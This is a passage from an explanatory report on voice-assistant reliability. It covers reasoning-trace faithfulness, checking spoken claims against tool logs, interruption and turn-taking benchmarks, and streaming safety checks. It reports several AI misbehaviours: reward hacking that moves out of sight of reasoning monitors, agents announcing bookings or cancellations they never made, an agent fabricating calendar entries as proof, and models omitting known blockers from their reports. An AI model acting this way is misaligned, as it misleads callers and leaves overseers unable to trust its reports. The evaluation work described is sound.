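One possible remedy is to make the model cite its evidence. Subakan's slides describe a newer method that trains a model to give the times of the speech it relies on, such as "from 5.98s to 14.80s, the first speaker expresses frustration". The trained model paid more attention to the audio and scored higher than the models it was compared with. Attention doesn't prove that the model used the audio, but the times make that easier to check, because a tester can silence that segment and ask the question again. *Right Answers, Inconsistent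 Evidence* (2026) also audits audio models with counterfactual tests that change individual sources of sound.

The two models in the main study are older than the assistants people now use, and the tests covered written reasoning traces, not live conversation. The next section covers the separate question of whether an assistant's spoken progress reports match its actions.

### Can an unfaithful trace still be useful?

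A trace can be incomplete and still reveal a problem. If the clinic assistant's trace reads "The cancellation failed, but I'll tell her it worked", the developer learns that the model planned to lie, even if the trace doesn't explain why. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one model read the reasoning that another, OpenAI's o3-mini, produced while writing code. This could catch cheating far better than monitoring only o3-mini's actions and output.

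Reasoning that shows a fault is therefore more informative than reasoning that shows none. A developer who reads thousands of traces can find a recurring fault even if 30% of them leave it out, but a single trace with no visible fault is only weak evidence that its answer is sound.

Training can make traces less useful as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run in which the model's written reasoning also affected its score. The concern was shortcuts, also called reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without properly doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

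- The model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%.
- Signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%.
- The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a similar run that didn't score the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts at roughly the same rate. This is good evidence that scoring the reasoning made the model mention shortcuts less often, although it comes from one small run that Google didn't use for any released model.

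Google says it doesn't train its models directly against the systems that monitor their reasoning, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. In the run that scored the reasoning, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts at the end, so a monitor would have caught many of them. But a developer who tracked only how often the model discussed shortcuts would have thought the problem was shrinking while it grew.

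## Does what the assistant says aloud match what it is doing?

What a voice assistant says aloud does not always match what it is doing. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 voice agents on simulated calls to a bank, and 10 of them at least once announced an action or a fact that their own logs contradicted or did not support.

A written reasoning trace may already leave out what produced the answer, and spoken narration can leave out more. To turn the trace into speech, the assistant, or in some systems a different model, selects a few points, shortens them and sometimes translates them. Information can be lost at each step. In Young's tests of text models, for example, most traces mentioned the planted hint but most final answers did not.

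### Filler, progress, reasons and results

While the clinic's assistant works on *Quiero cancelar the Tuesday appointment, no la del jueves*, it might say four kinds of thing:

| Kind | Example | False if | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | "One moment" | Nothing follows | See whether an answer or action came next |
| Progress | "I'm checking your booking" | No check is running | Compare the time of the words with the time of the tool call |
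| Reason | "I'm cancelling Tuesday's because you want to keep Thursday's" | Something else determined the choice | Change the stated reason and see whether the choice changes |
| Result | "It's cancelled" | The appointment is still in the calendar | Look in the calendar |

Filler conveys the least about what the assistant is doing, but it still leads the caller to wait. If the voice model never delegated her request, she is waiting for nothing. A false progress report can become true a second later, so a tester needs exact times for both the speech and the actions it describes. Spoken results matter most because the caller acts on them, and they are also the easiest to check.

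Reasons are the hardest to check, because it takes hint or counterfactual tests to find out whether the stated reason determined the choice.

An assistant can make several kinds of claim in one sentence. If it says "I've found Tuesday's appointment, so I'm cancelling it now", it is reporting a result, a reason and an action in progress, and any of the three could be false.

### Thinking aloud to fill the silence

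*Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud*, published by Meta and the Chinese University of Hong Kong in September 2026, describes an assistant with separate streams for reasoning and speaking. The main model, with 7 billion parameters, writes the reasoning trace. A much smaller model, with 0.5 billion, receives the question and the main model's internal representation of its reasoning so far, and writes short remarks for the user. Three events can trigger a remark:

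1. The user finishes speaking. The first remark always starts at this point, before any reasoning.
2. The reasoning reaches a milestone. The model learned from examples to trigger a remark after a paragraph that reaches a preliminary conclusion.
3. The assistant runs out of things to say. If a remark ends while the reasoning continues, the system starts another, usually based on the latest completed paragraph.

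When the reasoning ends, the system cancels any remarks it has not yet turned into sound. It lets the current remark finish and then gives the answer.

The researchers compared this with two other versions of the assistant on Spoken-MQA, the test of spoken arithmetic and word problems:

| | Accuracy | Silence during reasoning | Extra wait once the answer was ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without reasoning | 74.5% | | |
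| Reason in silence, then answer | 88.5% | 12.82 s | None |
| Think aloud | 87.6% | 0.36 s | 4.34 s |

Thinking aloud removed nearly all the silence and lowered accuracy by about one point. But the remarks delayed the answer by more than four seconds, because the assistant was still talking when the answer was ready. Without the rules for starting and cancelling remarks during a conversation, the delay was 19.92 seconds.

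Listeners preferred the talking version in 85.3% of comparisons on 50 problems. Because the comparison was with silence, the result doesn't show whether they valued the content of the remarks or would have been as happy with "let me think".

The study measured delay, accuracy, speech quality and preference, but not whether the spoken remarks accurately describe the reasoning. The researchers noticed that the remarks generally agreed with the final answers, but the design makes this likely even if the remarks describe the reasoning inaccurately. To create the training data, a text model wrote each remark after seeing the final answer, following an instruction to make it sound like a "partially formed spoken thought". It then rewrote the answer to fit the remarks. In use, the system adds each remark to the reasoning before the main model writes its answer, so a mistaken remark could influence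 the answer.

One of the paper's examples shows that a remark can reveal little about the assistant's reasoning. A user asks how many fish disappeared from a pond that started with 7 goldfish and 12 catfish and now has 15 fish. The assistant begins, "Okay, I need to figure out how many fish disappeared". The system produces this remark before the reasoning starts, even though it sounds like thinking. The reasoning finishes during the remark, so the system cancels the other two remarks, and the user hears the question again and then the answer.

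Remarks based on real reasoning could be more useful, because a caller could catch a misunderstanding before the assistant acts on it. In another example, the assistant says it has realised that a shore "64 seconds away" is actually 64 feet away, and the user corrects it. The researchers present this only as a possible future use and did not test it.

### One model explaining another

*AsyncVoice Agent* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to reason and another, GPT-4o, to explain the reasoning aloud. The backend labels each message as a thought, a status update or the answer. GPT-4o turns the messages into spoken explanations as they arrive, and the user can interrupt with questions.

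The system produced its first sound after about 15 milliseconds. At 40 tokens a second, a model needs 25 milliseconds to write one token, so the first sound almost certainly didn't describe any reasoning. A version that finished reasoning before explaining anything took 9.5 to 27.2 seconds, but scored 2 to 5 points higher on the tasks.

This study measured part of faithfulness. GPT-4o rated how consistent the spoken explanations were with the backend's written reasoning on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.73. Lin and colleagues conclude that the explanations "faithfully represent backend reasoning processes". That goes too far, because the ratings cover only whether the speech matches the written reasoning. If the backend wrote a false reason and GPT-4o repeated it accurately, the explanation would still score well. GPT-4o also wrote the explanations it rated, and the paper reports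 no human check of the ratings.

According to the paper's abstract, users can steer the reasoning at any time, but in the version tested, information flowed only from the backend to the explainer. The paper leaves sending users' feedback to the backend for future work. If the clinic's caller interrupted such a system to say "No, Thursday's", the explainer could acknowledge her correction while the backend carried on cancelling Tuesday's appointment.

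### Comparing the speech with the log

A tester can check progress and results by putting the assistant's words and its tool calls on the same timeline. OpenAI's guide to evaluating GPT-Live agents recommends this and sets out three checks:

1. Did the voice model delegate the right work?
2. Did the backend complete the right action?
3. Did the voice model accurately report the verified result?

Here is an invented timeline for the clinic call:

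| Time | What the caller hears | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | *Un momento* ("One moment") | Nothing yet |
| 1.2 s | *Estoy buscando su cita* ("I'm looking for your appointment") | The voice model has delegated "cancel Tuesday's, keep Thursday's", and the calendar search is running |
| 3.5 s | *Listo, cancelé la cita del martes* ("Done, I cancelled Tuesday's appointment") | The backend has just sent the cancellation |
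| 5.1 s | Nothing | The calendar rejects the cancellation |

The voice model delegated the right work, so the call passes the first check. It fails the second because Tuesday's appointment is still in the calendar. It fails the third because the assistant announced success before it had a result and never corrected itself. If the calendar had accepted the cancellation at 5.1 seconds, the announcement would have been premature but turned out to be true, and a tester who looked only at the final calendar would have missed the problem.

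*Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, splits the second check further into producing a tool call, sending it and finding out what happened. In the timeline, the backend did the first two, but the assistant spoke as if it had done all three.

One of OpenAI's test cases resembles the clinic caller's problem with *no*. A customer asks for a table on "August 7—sorry, August 6". To pass, the assistant must make exactly one reservation, for August 6, and confirm it only after the booking tool succeeds.

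The guide also includes a recorded run in which the assistant made the correct reservation but may have misreported what it was doing. A simulated caller asks for a table, and the assistant delegates the request, says "Checking that now" and confirms the booking less than three seconds later. The run passed because the reservation was correct, although the assistant had made only one of the two expected tool calls. The guide doesn't specify which call was missing, but since the reservation existed, it was probably the check for a free table. If so, the assistant may have said it was checking without running a separate check. Developers can mark a step as critical so that a run fails if the assistant skips it.

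The way developers measure delay can reward this kind of talk. OpenAI's guide counts an opening phrase such as "Let me check" as a response, so an assistant can score well for speed by saying it immediately. As a safeguard, the guide recommends asking some questions that the assistant can answer from information it already has, and requiring it not to imply that it did any work.

The third check also has to cover the audio, because an assistant can write a confirmation code correctly but mispronounce a letter. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two automated judges. One compares what the assistant said and did with its instructions, the tool results and the caller's requests. The other checks the audio for errors in details such as codes, dates and amounts. A conversation passes for accuracy only if both judges pass it and the final database is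 exactly right. But the first judge's pass mark is only 0.5, so a pass doesn't guarantee that every statement was true.

### How often do assistants claim work they haven't done?

Under the grading rules in *SALMONN-duo* (2026), which describes a full-duplex voice agent, a reply fails if it claims that a lookup or change succeeded when the tool failed, returned nothing or never finished. The rules treat invented facts separately. For example, saying "I cancelled it" after an error message would be a mismatch with a tool result, while saying "the doctor is on holiday" without evidence would be an invented fact.

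The two best counts of such claims in voice agents come from Veris AI, which runs the platform it used for the tests. In *VAmoS Bench*, 11 agents took 3,300 simulated calls about bank cards. An AI judge compared each conversation with the tool calls and explained every failure. When Meyer and colleagues reviewed the explanations, they found at least 27 clear mismatches between words and actions:

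- 14 claims with no supporting tool evidence
- 9 claims that were premature or misstated the existing situation
- 4 claims that contradicted a tool result

In one call, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a pending card replacement and ordered a new one. The log contained one order and no cancellation.

The researchers found 27 mismatches in 3,300 calls. This rate of less than 1% is a minimum, because they counted a mismatch only if the judge had failed the call on some criterion and mentioned the mismatch in its explanation. Only seven of the 27 came from a criterion that directly required a truthful account.

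*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), the second test, evaluated 14 voice systems, including GPT-Live, on calls to an electricity company. The simulated callers believed they had achieved their goal in 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of those (54.2%) failed the check against the tool results and the company's rules. This figure is much larger than the first test's, but it is easy to misread.

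A call also failed if the agent left out a required figure or broke a rule about the order of steps, so 54.2% is not the share of those calls in which the agent lied. The callers were AI models too, and people might be harder to satisfy. But the callers could judge only by what they heard, as a real customer would, so the result is good evidence that a caller can be satisfied even when the task hasn't been completed.

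An assistant can also create false evidence for a false claim. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was booking flights through a web browser. The agent announced success without capturing the page that would have confirmed the booking. It then added both flights to the user's real calendar, marked them "confirmed" and told the user that the booking was complete. The calendar entries couldn't show whether the flights had been booked, because the agent had written them itself. To check the clinic's assistant, a tester should look at the appointment system, not at a note the assistant left in the patient's file.

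### An honest voice with an incomplete report

The voice model can repeat the backend's report accurately and still mislead the caller. Suppose her Tuesday appointment includes a blood test booked in a separate laboratory calendar that the backend can't open. The backend cancels the appointment and reports "Tuesday's appointment is cancelled" without mentioning the blood test. The voice model has no access to the missing fact, so it repeats the report to the caller, and the laboratory still expects her.

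OpenAI has found this kind of omission in its newest text models, and describes it in the "Blocker Deception" section of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to the passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra in two of OpenAI's tests to leave out obstacles they knew about, such as a missing file, when they reported on their work. In other respects the new models behaved as well as GPT-6 Astra or better.

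In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. One reason was how the model reported its work to users, since in some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions.

None of these tests involved voice assistants, so they don't show how often a caller would hear an incomplete report. But a developer who uses such a model as the backend takes on that risk, and a better voice model wouldn't remove it. OpenAI says the instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. A developer using a different agent would need to write and test similar instructions.

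An assistant's backend can report a tool's result accurately and still give the customer a wrong answer. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, every system failed three tasks in which a customer's bill was up to date but an instalment on a separate payment plan was overdue. The account tool covered only the bill, so it reported zero arrears, and the agents repeated that figure without checking the payment-plan tool.

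For this reason, a tester should compare what the assistant says with the state of all the relevant systems, not just with the backend's summary. The developer can also send the voice model more than a summary. If the model received "appointment: cancelled; blood test: access refused", it could at least tell the caller that something was left to do.

### When the narration is in another language

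The clinic's backend might reason in English while the assistant speaks Spanish. The narration is then a translation as well as a summary, and small changes in wording can change the meaning. "Cancellation requested" might become *cita cancelada* ("appointment cancelled"), which turns a request into a result. Saying *cancelé* ("I cancelled") instead of *estoy cancelando* ("I'm cancelling") would likewise present an action in progress as complete.

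Neither *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* nor *AsyncVoice Agent* tested narration in a different language from the trace, so the 4.73 rating does not measure how well explanations are translated. Ray and colleagues' reviewers heard "user id" in Spanish replies, which is some evidence that wording from tools and instructions can reach the speech untranslated. This makes the speech less fluent, but a fluent translation that gives the wrong status would do more harm.

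A fair test would be to narrate the same traces in English and Spanish and ask bilingual listeners to compare each version with the log. They would check which appointment the assistant mentioned, what it claimed to have done, whether it said the action was finished and whether it mentioned any obstacle. Errors in both languages would suggest a problem with the summarising, and any extra errors in Spanish would suggest that translation added them. Testing mixed-language narration would require a third version.

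### Does asking for reasons change the decision?

A developer might ask an assistant to reason before it acts so that the developer can check the reasoning, but this can change what the assistant does. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied text models that follow a group conversation and decide at each point whether to speak. The models were meant to speak, for example, to correct a factual error or supply a missing definition.

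They tested their main model, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, then trained it to make the decision directly and tested it both ways again.

| | Spoke when it should have stayed silent | Stayed silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without reasoning | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| Original, with reasoning | 23.2% | 57.9% |
| Trained to decide directly, without reasoning | 27.6% | 7.9% |
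| Trained to decide directly, with reasoning | 62.4% | 23.7% |

Without reasoning, the original model spoke almost every time. With reasoning, it was much more selective but missed more than half of the moments when it should have spoken. The version trained to decide directly was the best overall, but it gave no reasons for its decisions. Asking it to reason made it more likely to speak at the wrong time and to miss moments when it should have spoken.

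Reasoning made the original Qwen3-8B speak less often but made GPT-5.1 speak more often. Turning reasoning on raised the share of moments when GPT-5.1 interrupted but should have stayed silent from 47.3% to 73.2%.

Mendi and Bent then tested whether the content of the reasoning affected Qwen3-8B's decisions. It did, but less than simply cutting the reasoning short would suggest. Cutting it short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the usual format, which pushed the model back towards speaking all the time. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning did bring the decisions closer to the original ones.

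The evidence is limited because the conversations were synthetic text, and the percentages in the table imply that only 38 of the 400 test moments called for the model to speak. A full-duplex voice assistant also makes a similar decision many times a second, with far less time to reason. Still, the result suggests that if the clinic tests its assistant with reasoning on, then turns reasoning off to save time on real calls, the assistant may interrupt patients much more or much less than it did in testing.

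## How reliably do voice assistants finish a task when people interrupt?

The best voice assistants now complete about 80% of simulated customer-service calls on a single attempt, but an assistant that completes a task once may fail it the next time. Interruptions also cause mistakes, although the main test of this covers only older models.

### Pauses, murmurs and other voices

Suppose the clinic's assistant is talking to the caller about her appointments. It has a fraction of a second to interpret each sound or silence from her end:

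| The caller | Possible meanings | If the assistant guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after *no* | She has finished, or she is about to add *la del jueves* | It cuts her off, or leaves her waiting |
| Says *ajá* ("uh-huh") | She is following, or she wants to speak | It stops for no reason, or talks over her |
| Says *espera* ("wait") | She is talking to the assistant, or to her child | It answers a remark meant for someone else, or ignores her |

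An assistant that reacts to every sound will never ignore the caller, but it will also stop whenever she coughs.

Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, measured these errors in simulated phone calls with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. They tested GPT-Realtime-1.5, Grok Voice Agent and a live version of Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| | Responded or stopped talking when it should | Interruptions per 100 caller turns | Ignored sounds it should ignore |
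|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100% | 14 | 6% |
| xAI | 83% | 84 | 57% |
| Google | 69% | 21 | 54% |

The assistants were supposed to ignore murmurs such as "mm-hmm", coughs and sneezes, and remarks to other people, but OpenAI's model reacted to nearly all of them. In one call with Google's model, the customer interrupted to answer a question, and the assistant stopped talking but said nothing for five seconds. A few seconds later, the customer said "Give me a moment" to someone else, and the assistant interrupted itself to reply, "Sure, take your time."

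On a shared device, a second speaker may also have a request. *μ-Bench* (2026) tests this by having several users share one assistant.

### Turn-taking scores are high but hard to compare

Full-Duplex-Bench is a series of tests for these decisions. The first version covered pauses, murmurs, turn-taking and interruptions. Version 1.5 added more kinds of overlapping speech, and version 2 added longer conversations with an automated examiner.

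The independent tester Artificial Analysis runs part of the first two versions. In late November 2026, StepAudio 3 Realtime had the highest score, 98.9%. GPT-Live-1 scored 94.9% with GPT-6 Astra as its backend model and 97.3% with GPT-6 Sol. A system with a high score can still be unpleasant to talk to. In a separate speed test, StepAudio 3 Realtime took 8.83 seconds to produce its first sound.

In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench. But Artificial Analysis gives GPT-Realtime-2.1 95.7% at high reasoning effort, and no model could score 30 points above that. The two organisations must have used different parts of the test or scored it differently, so their figures are not comparable.

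The results also depend on the kind of call. GPT-Realtime-1.5 reacted to nearly every murmur and cough in *τ-Voice*, but it scored 95.7% in Artificial Analysis's test, where one of the four categories is whether the assistant keeps talking when the listener murmurs. Noisy phone audio and the settings each tester used to detect the end of a turn may each explain part of the difference.

Good turn-taking is a poor predictor of whether an assistant can complete a task. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial systems on simulated calls about subjects such as banking, healthcare and travel. Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic was the best at ignoring distractions, scoring at least 96% in every subject, but it completed only 1.1% of its tasks, and a system that does very little has few chances to interrupt anyone.

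### People who change their minds mid-sentence

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds tasks that require tools and uses recordings of real people. Twelve speakers recorded 100 requests in English with natural pauses, "um"s and corrections, such as asking for a flight to New York and then changing it to Boston. The assistant passes only if it calls exactly the right tools with exactly the right details.

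| | All requests | Requests with a self-correction | Started talking before the user finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 60% | 58.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 54% | 35.3% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (live version) | 49% | 47.1% | 14.1% |
| Cascaded system (Whisper, GPT-4o and speech synthesis) | 45% | 17.6% | 33.0% |
| Grok | 43% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| Ultravox v0.7 | 41% | 35.3% | 47.9% |

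The self-correction scores rest on about 20 recordings, so one recording changes a score by roughly five points. The cascaded system's low score is still notable because its text model would receive all of a corrected sentence, such as "New York, actually Boston", if the transcript were accurate. The system also started talking early in a third of cases, so it may sometimes have acted before receiving the correction.

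Some systems called a tool before the user had finished speaking. Grok did this in 41.6% of cases but interrupted users less often than Ultravox, which tended to say something like "Let me check on that" while they were still talking. Starting early is sensible for a search, because it saves time and the assistant can discard the result, but it is dangerous for a cancellation, because the appointment may be gone before the caller corrects herself.

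Gemini 3.1 Flash Live answered fastest, after 4.25 seconds on average, but didn't respond to 22 of the 100 requests. An average delay leaves out unanswered requests, so a buyer needs to see both figures.

### What happens to the task after an interruption?

An assistant can stop talking when a caller interrupts and still lose track of what the caller wanted. In *EchoChain*, Modi, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested four voice models for this problem. The researchers work for Labelbox, which offers to customise the test for clients.

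The test runs the first exchange without interruption to establish what the user wants. In later exchanges, it plays an interruption, generated in advance, at a fixed delay after the assistant starts speaking, so that the interruption comes at about the same point for every model. Human reviewers then write criteria for each conversation, and a model passes only if its reply meets all of them.

Modi and colleagues found three patterns of failure. In each of the invented clinic examples below, the caller has interrupted a list of available appointments to say *solo after five* ("only after five").

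| Pattern | Example from the test | In the clinic call |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual inertia: the assistant continues as if nothing had changed | It acknowledges that the user wants to avoid caffeine, then recommends a drink that contains it | It says "Of course, after five" and offers 10 a.m. |
| Interruption amnesia: it forgets an earlier requirement | It gives times in two time zones after one interruption, then drops one zone after the next | It offers 5:30, she interrupts to ask about parking, and it then offers 10 a.m. |
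| Objective displacement: it deals with the interruption and abandons the original request | The user asks for an addition to a comparison of regulations, and it never finishes the comparison | It answers the parking question and never returns to the appointments |

No system passed half of the 200 conversations:

| | Passed | Inertia | Amnesia | Displacement | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
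| Grok Voice Agent | 48.5% | 42 | 39 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-realtime (August 2025) | 45.0% | 29 | 45 | 35 | 1 |
| Nova 2 Sonic | 26.5% | 73 | 53 | 16 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (live version) | 16.5% | 38 | 65 | 64 | 0 |

These pass rates are probably lower than they would be for ordinary interruptions, because the test included a conversation only if an automatic classifier judged that one of the four models had failed it.

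To separate the effect of interrupting from the difficulty of the task, Modi and colleagues repeated 48 of the conversations but gave the same new information after the assistant had finished speaking. Failures across the four models fell from 92 to 55, a drop of 40%. Interruptions therefore appear to cause a substantial share of the failures, but the models also had trouble updating a plan when nobody interrupted.

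Chance may account for some of the drop. *Introducing EchoChain* (Modi, 2026), Labelbox's announcement, describes the comparison as replaying conversations that had failed. A model that fails once will sometimes succeed on a second attempt, even under the same conditions. Replaying the same conversations with the interruption left in would show how often that happens.

GPT-Live-1, Gemini 4 Live and the other newer models appear to have no published EchoChain results. OpenAI says GPT-Live-1 handles interruptions better because a single model processes incoming and outgoing audio together. That should help it detect an interruption, but it may still fail to combine the new information with the old request.

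An assistant that delegates work to a backend also has to stop or redirect the backend when the caller changes her request. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tests this with simulated users who add, withdraw or reprioritise requests while the tools are running. Some also interrupt the assistant while it reads out a result, and it has to resume from where it stopped.

### Simulated callers with tools

*τ-Voice* combines interruptions with complete customer-service tasks. It comes from Sierra, a company that builds voice agents, and a test call works like this:

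1. A language model plays the caller, following instructions such as "exchange the jigsaw puzzle and correct my address".
2. A speech synthesiser reads the caller's words aloud, and software can add noise, phone compression and gaps in the connection.
3. The caller and the assistant exchange audio in slices of 200 milliseconds, so both can talk at once.
4. While the assistant speaks, a language model decides every two seconds whether the caller should interrupt or murmur "mm-hmm".
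5. After the call, a program compares the company's database with the correct final state. For some tasks, a language model also checks what the assistant told the caller.

Checking the database prevents an assistant from passing just because it sounds convincing. In one call, the assistant said it had updated the customer's shipping address, but it hadn't used any tool.

GPT-5 completed 85% of the original 278 tasks in text. The three voice systems completed 31–51% with clear audio and no interruptions, and 26–38% under realistic conditions. Much of the gap between GPT-5 and the voice systems appeared even without interruptions. Part of it reflects GPT-5's reasoning, since GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason before answering, completed only 54%.

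Ray and colleagues also added each difficulty separately to the shopping tasks. Interruptions, murmurs and side remarks lowered OpenAI's score from 71% to 57% and Google's from 45% to 33%. xAI's score rose from 48% to 52%, probably by chance. Accents affected xAI most, lowering its score from 48% to 30%, but barely affected Google.

Two reviewers examined 91 failed calls and blamed the assistant for 77 and the simulated caller for 14. The most common obstacle was verifying the customer's identity, because the assistants misheard names and email addresses even when the caller spelled them out. A caller who can't get past this step can't cancel anything, even if the assistant handles interruptions well. In an example from Sierra, a caller spells a confirmation code but fails the identity check because the assistant gets one letter wrong. Bhosale and colleagues found that systems misheard about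 one in six spoken credentials over a simulated phone line.

### Current scores and their versions

Newer systems do much better, but some of their scores come from a second version of *τ-Voice*. Artificial Analysis, which has run both, warns that the scores are not comparable:

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 278 | 150 |
| Simulated caller | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5 |
| Caller voices | 7, with several accents | 2 |
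| Maximum length of call | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |

Gemini 4 Live scores 79.6% on version 2.0 at its high thinking level, up from 65.1% for Gemini 3.8 Live, according to Mediasat's *Gemini 4 Live and Live Translate* (2026). Both figures come from Google. Version 2.0 has only two caller voices, so it is probably a weaker test than version 1.0 of how well a system handles accents.

When OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 to developers in September 2026, it said the model ranked first on "Tau3", a set of spoken airline, shopping and telecom tasks. The backend for that result was GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis lists a score of 74.5% for this combination and 59.3% for GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Sol at low effort. Both combinations use the same voice model, so the 15-point difference comes from the backend and its settings.

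GPT-Live-1 may have since lost first place to Phonic 1.1, which Artificial Analysis listed at 82.8% by late November. However, the leaderboard's summary table doesn't show which version of the index each score comes from. GPT-Realtime-2's 39.8% matches the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June, so it appears to come from version 1.0. Comparing it with GPT-Live-1's 74.5% could exaggerate OpenAI's progress.

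Gemini 4 Live's five-point lead over GPT-Live-1 is also uncertain because Google tested its own model, while an outside company, Artificial Analysis, tested GPT-Live-1. Artificial Analysis also gave GPT-Live-1 instructions that it didn't give other models, telling it to pass reasoning and tool calls to its backend.

Artificial Analysis also measures how often assistants complete tasks for human callers, and those scores are higher. GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra made the correct final tool calls in 87.4% of conversations, slightly fewer than the older GPT-realtime from August 2025 (89.4%). The tasks are simpler, such as booking a dental check-up for Tuesday at 9:30 or the earliest free morning. This test may be more informative than *τ-Voice* for a clinic that handles mostly routine bookings.

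### Can the assistant do it three times in a row?

A single-attempt score, often called pass@1, is an average over many tasks. A clinic also needs to know whether an assistant that cancelled an appointment correctly today will do it again tomorrow. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Gemini 4 Live's score would imply:

chance of three successes in a row = 0.796 × 0.796 × 0.796 = 0.504, or about 50%

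This estimate is pessimistic because failures tend to cluster on the harder tasks. At the other extreme, if the same fifth of the tasks failed every time and the rest always succeeded, the rate for three successes in a row would still be 79.6%. The true figure should lie between the two.

*DuplexWorld* measured where real systems fall in this range. Bhosale and colleagues ran each of 144 scenarios at least five times per system, and estimated how often three attempts would all succeed:

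| | One attempt | Three out of three | Three out of three if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 43.3% | 21.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 39.8% | 16.5% | 6.3% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini | 18.8% | 5.6% | 0.7% |

Failures clustered on certain tasks, but success was still inconsistent. GPT-Realtime-2.1 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 65.9% of tasks and every time on 21.2%. On about 45% of tasks, then, three attempts would produce both successes and failures. A developer who tried one of these tasks once and saw it work could easily conclude that the assistant was ready.

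Gemini 4 Live appears to have no published figure for how often it completes the same task on every attempt. Artificial Analysis runs the *τ-Voice* tasks three times but reports the average, which doesn't show whether the same tasks succeeded each time. In its newer, stricter test, τ-Entity, the assistant phones a customer of a clinic, hotel or garage to collect one missing detail, such as a date or a medication, and passes only if it records the detail correctly under each of three audio conditions.

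### Languages and mixed-language callers

Nearly all this evidence is in English. *DuplexWorld*, *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* and both versions of *τ-Voice* use only English, although some of their speakers have foreign accents. EchoChain's published examples are also in English.

The exception is *τ-Multilingual*, which extends *τ-Voice* to Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Korean and Mandarin. Ray and colleagues found that turn-taking errors varied by language. Systems more often failed to respond in Korean and more often interrupted in Mandarin. A system's turn-taking score in English may therefore not reliably predict its behaviour in another language.

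The Hinglish speaker in *τ-Multilingual* is the only mixed-language caller in these tests, and the paper gives no separate results for her. None of the tests measures what happens when the interruption itself changes the language. A simple experiment would be to have the clinic's assistant list appointments in Spanish and interrupt it at the same point in Spanish (*espera, solo después de las cinco*), English ("wait, only after five") or a mix of the two (*espera, solo after five*). If the assistant updated the list less often after the English or mixed interruption, the change of language would be the likely cause.

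## Do safeguards hold in live speech and across languages?

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-Live gave safer replies than ChatGPT's previous voice mode on most subjects, but the company published no safety scores by language. In a separate 2026 test of eight speech models, harmful replies were about twice as common in four other European languages as in English.

### Stopping a sentence that has already started

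A text chatbot can check a whole reply before showing it. A voice assistant speaks its reply while still generating it, so the caller may have heard half of a harmful sentence before a check stops it. How much she hears depends on the speed of the check and on how long the system holds back the audio:

harmful words heard = words spoken per second × (time the check takes − time the audio is held back)

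Suppose a safety check takes 1.6 seconds, counted from the first harmful word and including the wait for enough words to judge, and the assistant speaks 2.5 words a second. If no speech is held back, the assistant replies after 0.39 seconds, the delay Google reports for Gemini 4 Live. The other two figures are invented.

| Audio held back | Harmful words heard | Delay before every reply |
|---|---|---|
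| None | 4 | 0.39 s |
| 0.8 s | 2 | 1.19 s |
| 1.6 s | 0 | 1.99 s |

The extra delay applies to every reply, though nearly all are harmless. Systems that generate text well before they speak it, such as Qwen's, can avoid some of the delay.

A faster check is based on fewer words, so it will make more mistakes. If the clinic's assistant is saying "You can stop your blood thinner on Monday, if your doctor agrees" and a check cuts it off after "Monday", the caller hears a dangerous instruction without its condition. Word order makes this harder in some languages. The German sentence *Nehmen Sie die Tabletten am Dienstag nicht* means "Don't take the tablets on Tuesday", but without the last word, *nicht* ("not"), it is an instruction to take them.

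### What GPT-Live can do during a conversation

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes two layers of protection. OpenAI trained the voice models to respond safely, and separate checks examine what the user and the model say as the conversation unfolds. If a check detects something potentially unsafe, the system can:

- steer the model towards a safer reply
- interrupt the reply
- play a spoken safety message
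- show support resources as text
- end the conversation in higher-risk cases

When GPT-Live delegates a request, the backend model's own safety training applies to that work.

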